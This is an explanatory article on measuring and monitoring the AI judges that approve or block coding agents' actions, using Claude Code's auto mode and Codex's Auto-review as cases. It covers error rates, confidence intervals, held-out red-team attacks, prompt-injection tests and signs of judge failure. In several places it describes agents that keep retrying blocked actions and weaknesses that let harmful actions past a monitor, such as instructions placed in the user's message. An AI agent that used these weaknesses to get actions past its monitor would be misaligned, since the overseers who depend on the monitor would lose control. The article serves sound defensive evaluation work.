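At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the probability that any particular three checks in a row would all produce false blocks by chance is about one in 16 million. When three blocks in a row do occur, either the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't or the judge keeps making the same mistake. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. In that case, the user should add the missing server or repository to the configuration, since approving each action separately doesn't fix the cause.

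The limits on totals behave differently in long sessions. Auto mode would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 checks on average, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Codex's limit depends on the rate of denials, so a session can't trigger it just by being long. But if the judge refused every sixth request, Codex would never reach its limit, while auto mode would reach 20 blocks at the 120th check. A builder can use both kinds of limit.

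Users can overrule both judges. In Claude Code, they can open a list of recent denials and retry one with manual approval. Codex has a similar list, but an approval there covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the request. The reviewer is told that the user approved it, but can refuse again if policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial. These limits keep the override of one mistaken block from becoming a general permission.

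The harness should also distinguish a judge's rejection of an action from a failure to return a verdict. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The action still shouldn't run without a verdict, but the agent can reasonably submit it again.

### When nobody is available

An agent working overnight has no one to ask when an action is blocked. In Anthropic's original account of auto mode, Claude Code would end an unattended run when it reached the limit on blocks. Under the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but Claude keeps working. Ending the run can waste a night's work over a few false blocks, while continuing gives an agent pushing towards a harmful result more chances to reach it.

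A sensible compromise is to let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the blocked action, and to save the request for a person to read in the morning. The builder can still set a higher limit at which the whole run ends. A missing reply should never count as approval, and neither should a third rejection, although a third rejection did in *The Verifier Tax*.

Users can also settle some questions in advance. For automated runs with predictable needs, Anthropic suggests a mode that limits Claude Code to an exact list of tools and commands. Limits stated only in the conversation are less dependable. The classifier applies an instruction such as "don't push" by rereading the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the program itself enforces, for anything that must not happen.

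### Building a test for the judge

Real traffic is the best source for measuring false blocks, because it contains plenty of harmless work and invented examples tend to be cleaner. Someone still has to decide which blocks were false. OpenAI measured how often Auto-review approved requests that users had already approved. It refused 0.9% of them, but some of those refusals may have been correct, since users approve nearly everything. Someone who did not make the original decision should examine a sample of these disagreements.

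Misses are harder to measure because bad actions are rare. Anthropic collected its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the collection leaves out cases that nobody noticed. Builders therefore add synthetic cases and planted errors, which have their own problems.

One is that a judge can score well on dangerous examples just by being strict. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by giving each of their 102 dangerous tasks a "safe twin", with the same request and command but a harmless program behind the command. Without its report of effects, Caper's judge lowered the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 71.6% to 17.6%, which looks like good judgement. But it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only 1.0% of the twins.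 (They tested auto mode too, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result says little about the product as Anthropic runs it.)

The twins test whether a judge can recognise harm, while *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether it can recognise consent by presenting the same operation under four different authorisations. A judge that looks only at the operation can't get all four right. This is a useful test for auto mode, since most of its misses that Anthropic examined came from misreading the user's consent.

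The way a test introduces an action can change the verdict. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, tested auto mode by putting an instruction to take each action in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The agent then proposed the action and auto mode judged it. When the experimenters put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because the user seemed to have asked for it. A tester who put the instructions there would wrongly conclude that auto mode blocks nothing.

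An evaluation also has to account for cases that produce no result. In *Ajar*, the agent sometimes never issued the action, so auto mode was scored on fewer cases than the other defences. *Same Operation, Different Permission* keeps failed and missing outputs in the total, so a judge can't improve its score by crashing on hard cases. The labels need checking too. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares four coding agents, and every rate based on what the agents wrote depends on one adjudicator's decisions. The raw messages are public, so others can label them again.

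### How much 52 cases can show

Auto mode missed nine of the 52 real cases, or 17%. To estimate how far chance could have moved that figure, one can use a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If *x* is the observed share and *n* the number of cases, the 95% interval is

(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. For nine misses in 52 cases, this gives about 9% to 30%. The classifier might miss one overstepping action in eleven or nearly one in three. Narrowing the interval to about three points on either side would take around 600 cases.

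The other two figures have narrower intervals. The false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real calls has an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. On 1,000 synthetic data leaks, auto mode missed 5.7%, with an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for whether synthetic leaks resemble the real actions that agents take. The miss rate on real cases is three times as high, and it is more relevant to most builders even though it is less precise.

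The formula also assumes independent cases. The 160 test inputs in *Same Operation, Different Permission* come from only 40 scenarios and, according to its description, are not independent. If a judge misunderstands one scenario, it may get all four versions wrong. Wu and colleagues' 102 dangerous tasks come from 13 projects. Even if those tasks were independent, the single blocked twin would give an interval of 0.2% to 5.3%, which is too wide to tell whether Caper would interrupt a long run once or 20 times.

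### Held-out attacks and retests

A builder who improves a judge by studying its failures needs new cases to test whether the improvement generalizes. Apollo Research kept some of its attacks on auto mode secret for this reason.

The classifier's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those figures include attacks Anthropic had seen. On the secret attacks, the revised classifier caught half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it originally missed 12% of the secret attacks, it would now miss about 7.8%, an improvement of slightly over four percentage points. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. It warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

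The new misses matter even though the totals improved. A builder who compared only the totals might not notice that the judge had stopped catching a kind of attack it used to catch. Each retest should list the cases whose verdicts changed in either direction.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also raises the question of when the judge should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it may stop work that would never have done harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to catch it. Anyone scoring such a test has to settle the timing in advance, or the same verdict could count as a false block in one case and a success in another.

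Apollo expects to repeat such tests whenever a company releases a new version of its monitor or the risk from its models rises. A builder should do the same after changing the proposer or the judge's model, instructions or inputs. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate when auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to its documentation, seven later versions of Claude Code added new kinds of action that auto mode blocks by default, so both of the classifier's error rates may have changed.

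### Comparing published results

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that Auto-review had a recall of 90.3% on synthetic cases of overstepping. Auto mode's recall was 83% on real cases, but it did much better on synthetic ones, so these figures don't show that Auto-review is the better judge. Neither figure covers harmful actions that are never sent to the judge. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harmful actions in their tests happen inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check.

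Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When they include destructive deletions and data tampering, recall falls to 90.2%, so the miss rate is 14 times as high. They say the reviewer let these extra cases through mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. They may well be right, but testers should decide which cases are serious before they see the verdicts. Otherwise, they may be tempted to excuse the misses.

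Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run the only direct comparison of the two products. Its 720 attempts came from ten runs of each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The 5.83% success rate against Auto-review is 42 successes, which could come from as few as five scenarios. No attempt succeeded against auto mode, but when a test finds no successes in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. That is 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent, but about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are.

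Some design choices helped make the test fair. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at least one level below theirs, and the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model. However, Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying models rather than everything that protects a user. Willison calls Anthropic's statements about prompt injection "big claims". They would be more convincing if someone not paid by either company repeated the test with the version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since released.

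Outside researchers have since reported successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex with these gates switched on, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

### Signs that a judge is failing

Once a judge is in use, the operator sees what it approves and rejects, but not which approvals were mistakes. An approval rate that drifts towards 100% is a warning sign, because even a good judge wrongly blocks some proposals. Someone may have loosened the judge's instructions after complaints, or the judge may be running on a new, more lenient model.

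A steady approval rate is weak evidence that the judge still works, though. With one dangerous action in 1,000, the judge in the earlier example rejects about 48 of every 10,000 actions, and 40 of those rejections are false. If it stopped catching dangerous actions, rejections would fall only from 48 to 40, which is about as much as they vary by chance. Planted errors show a decline much more clearly. If the operator plants 100 a week, a fall in recall from 83% to 65% will usually be obvious. The harness must never run a planted command, whatever the verdict.

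When users override the judge more often, it may be blocking more harmless work, or they may have stopped reading its reasons. Five out of six blocks in the example are false, so most overrides would be justified, and the operator has to examine a sample to find out why overrides are rising. Users may also write rules that exempt their commands from any check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules but applies the rest.

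Some faults are found only later, when a colleague reverts a change or a customer complains. For each one, the operator should find out whether the action reached the judge, whether the judge had the evidence it needed and why it approved the action. If the action never reached the judge, a better model won't help. Positive user feedback can't replace this work, because nobody can react to a comment that the judge failed to make. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of reactions to their code reviewer's comments are positive, but this figure leaves out the problems it missed. They also observe that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes later, which is more relevant, although other improvements could also explain the drop.

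They also warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Suppose people used to catch 50% of all faults, and the new judge catches 40%. If both keep looking and their errors are independent, together they catch 70%. If people stop looking whenever the judge finds nothing, the team catches only 40%, less than it did without the judge.
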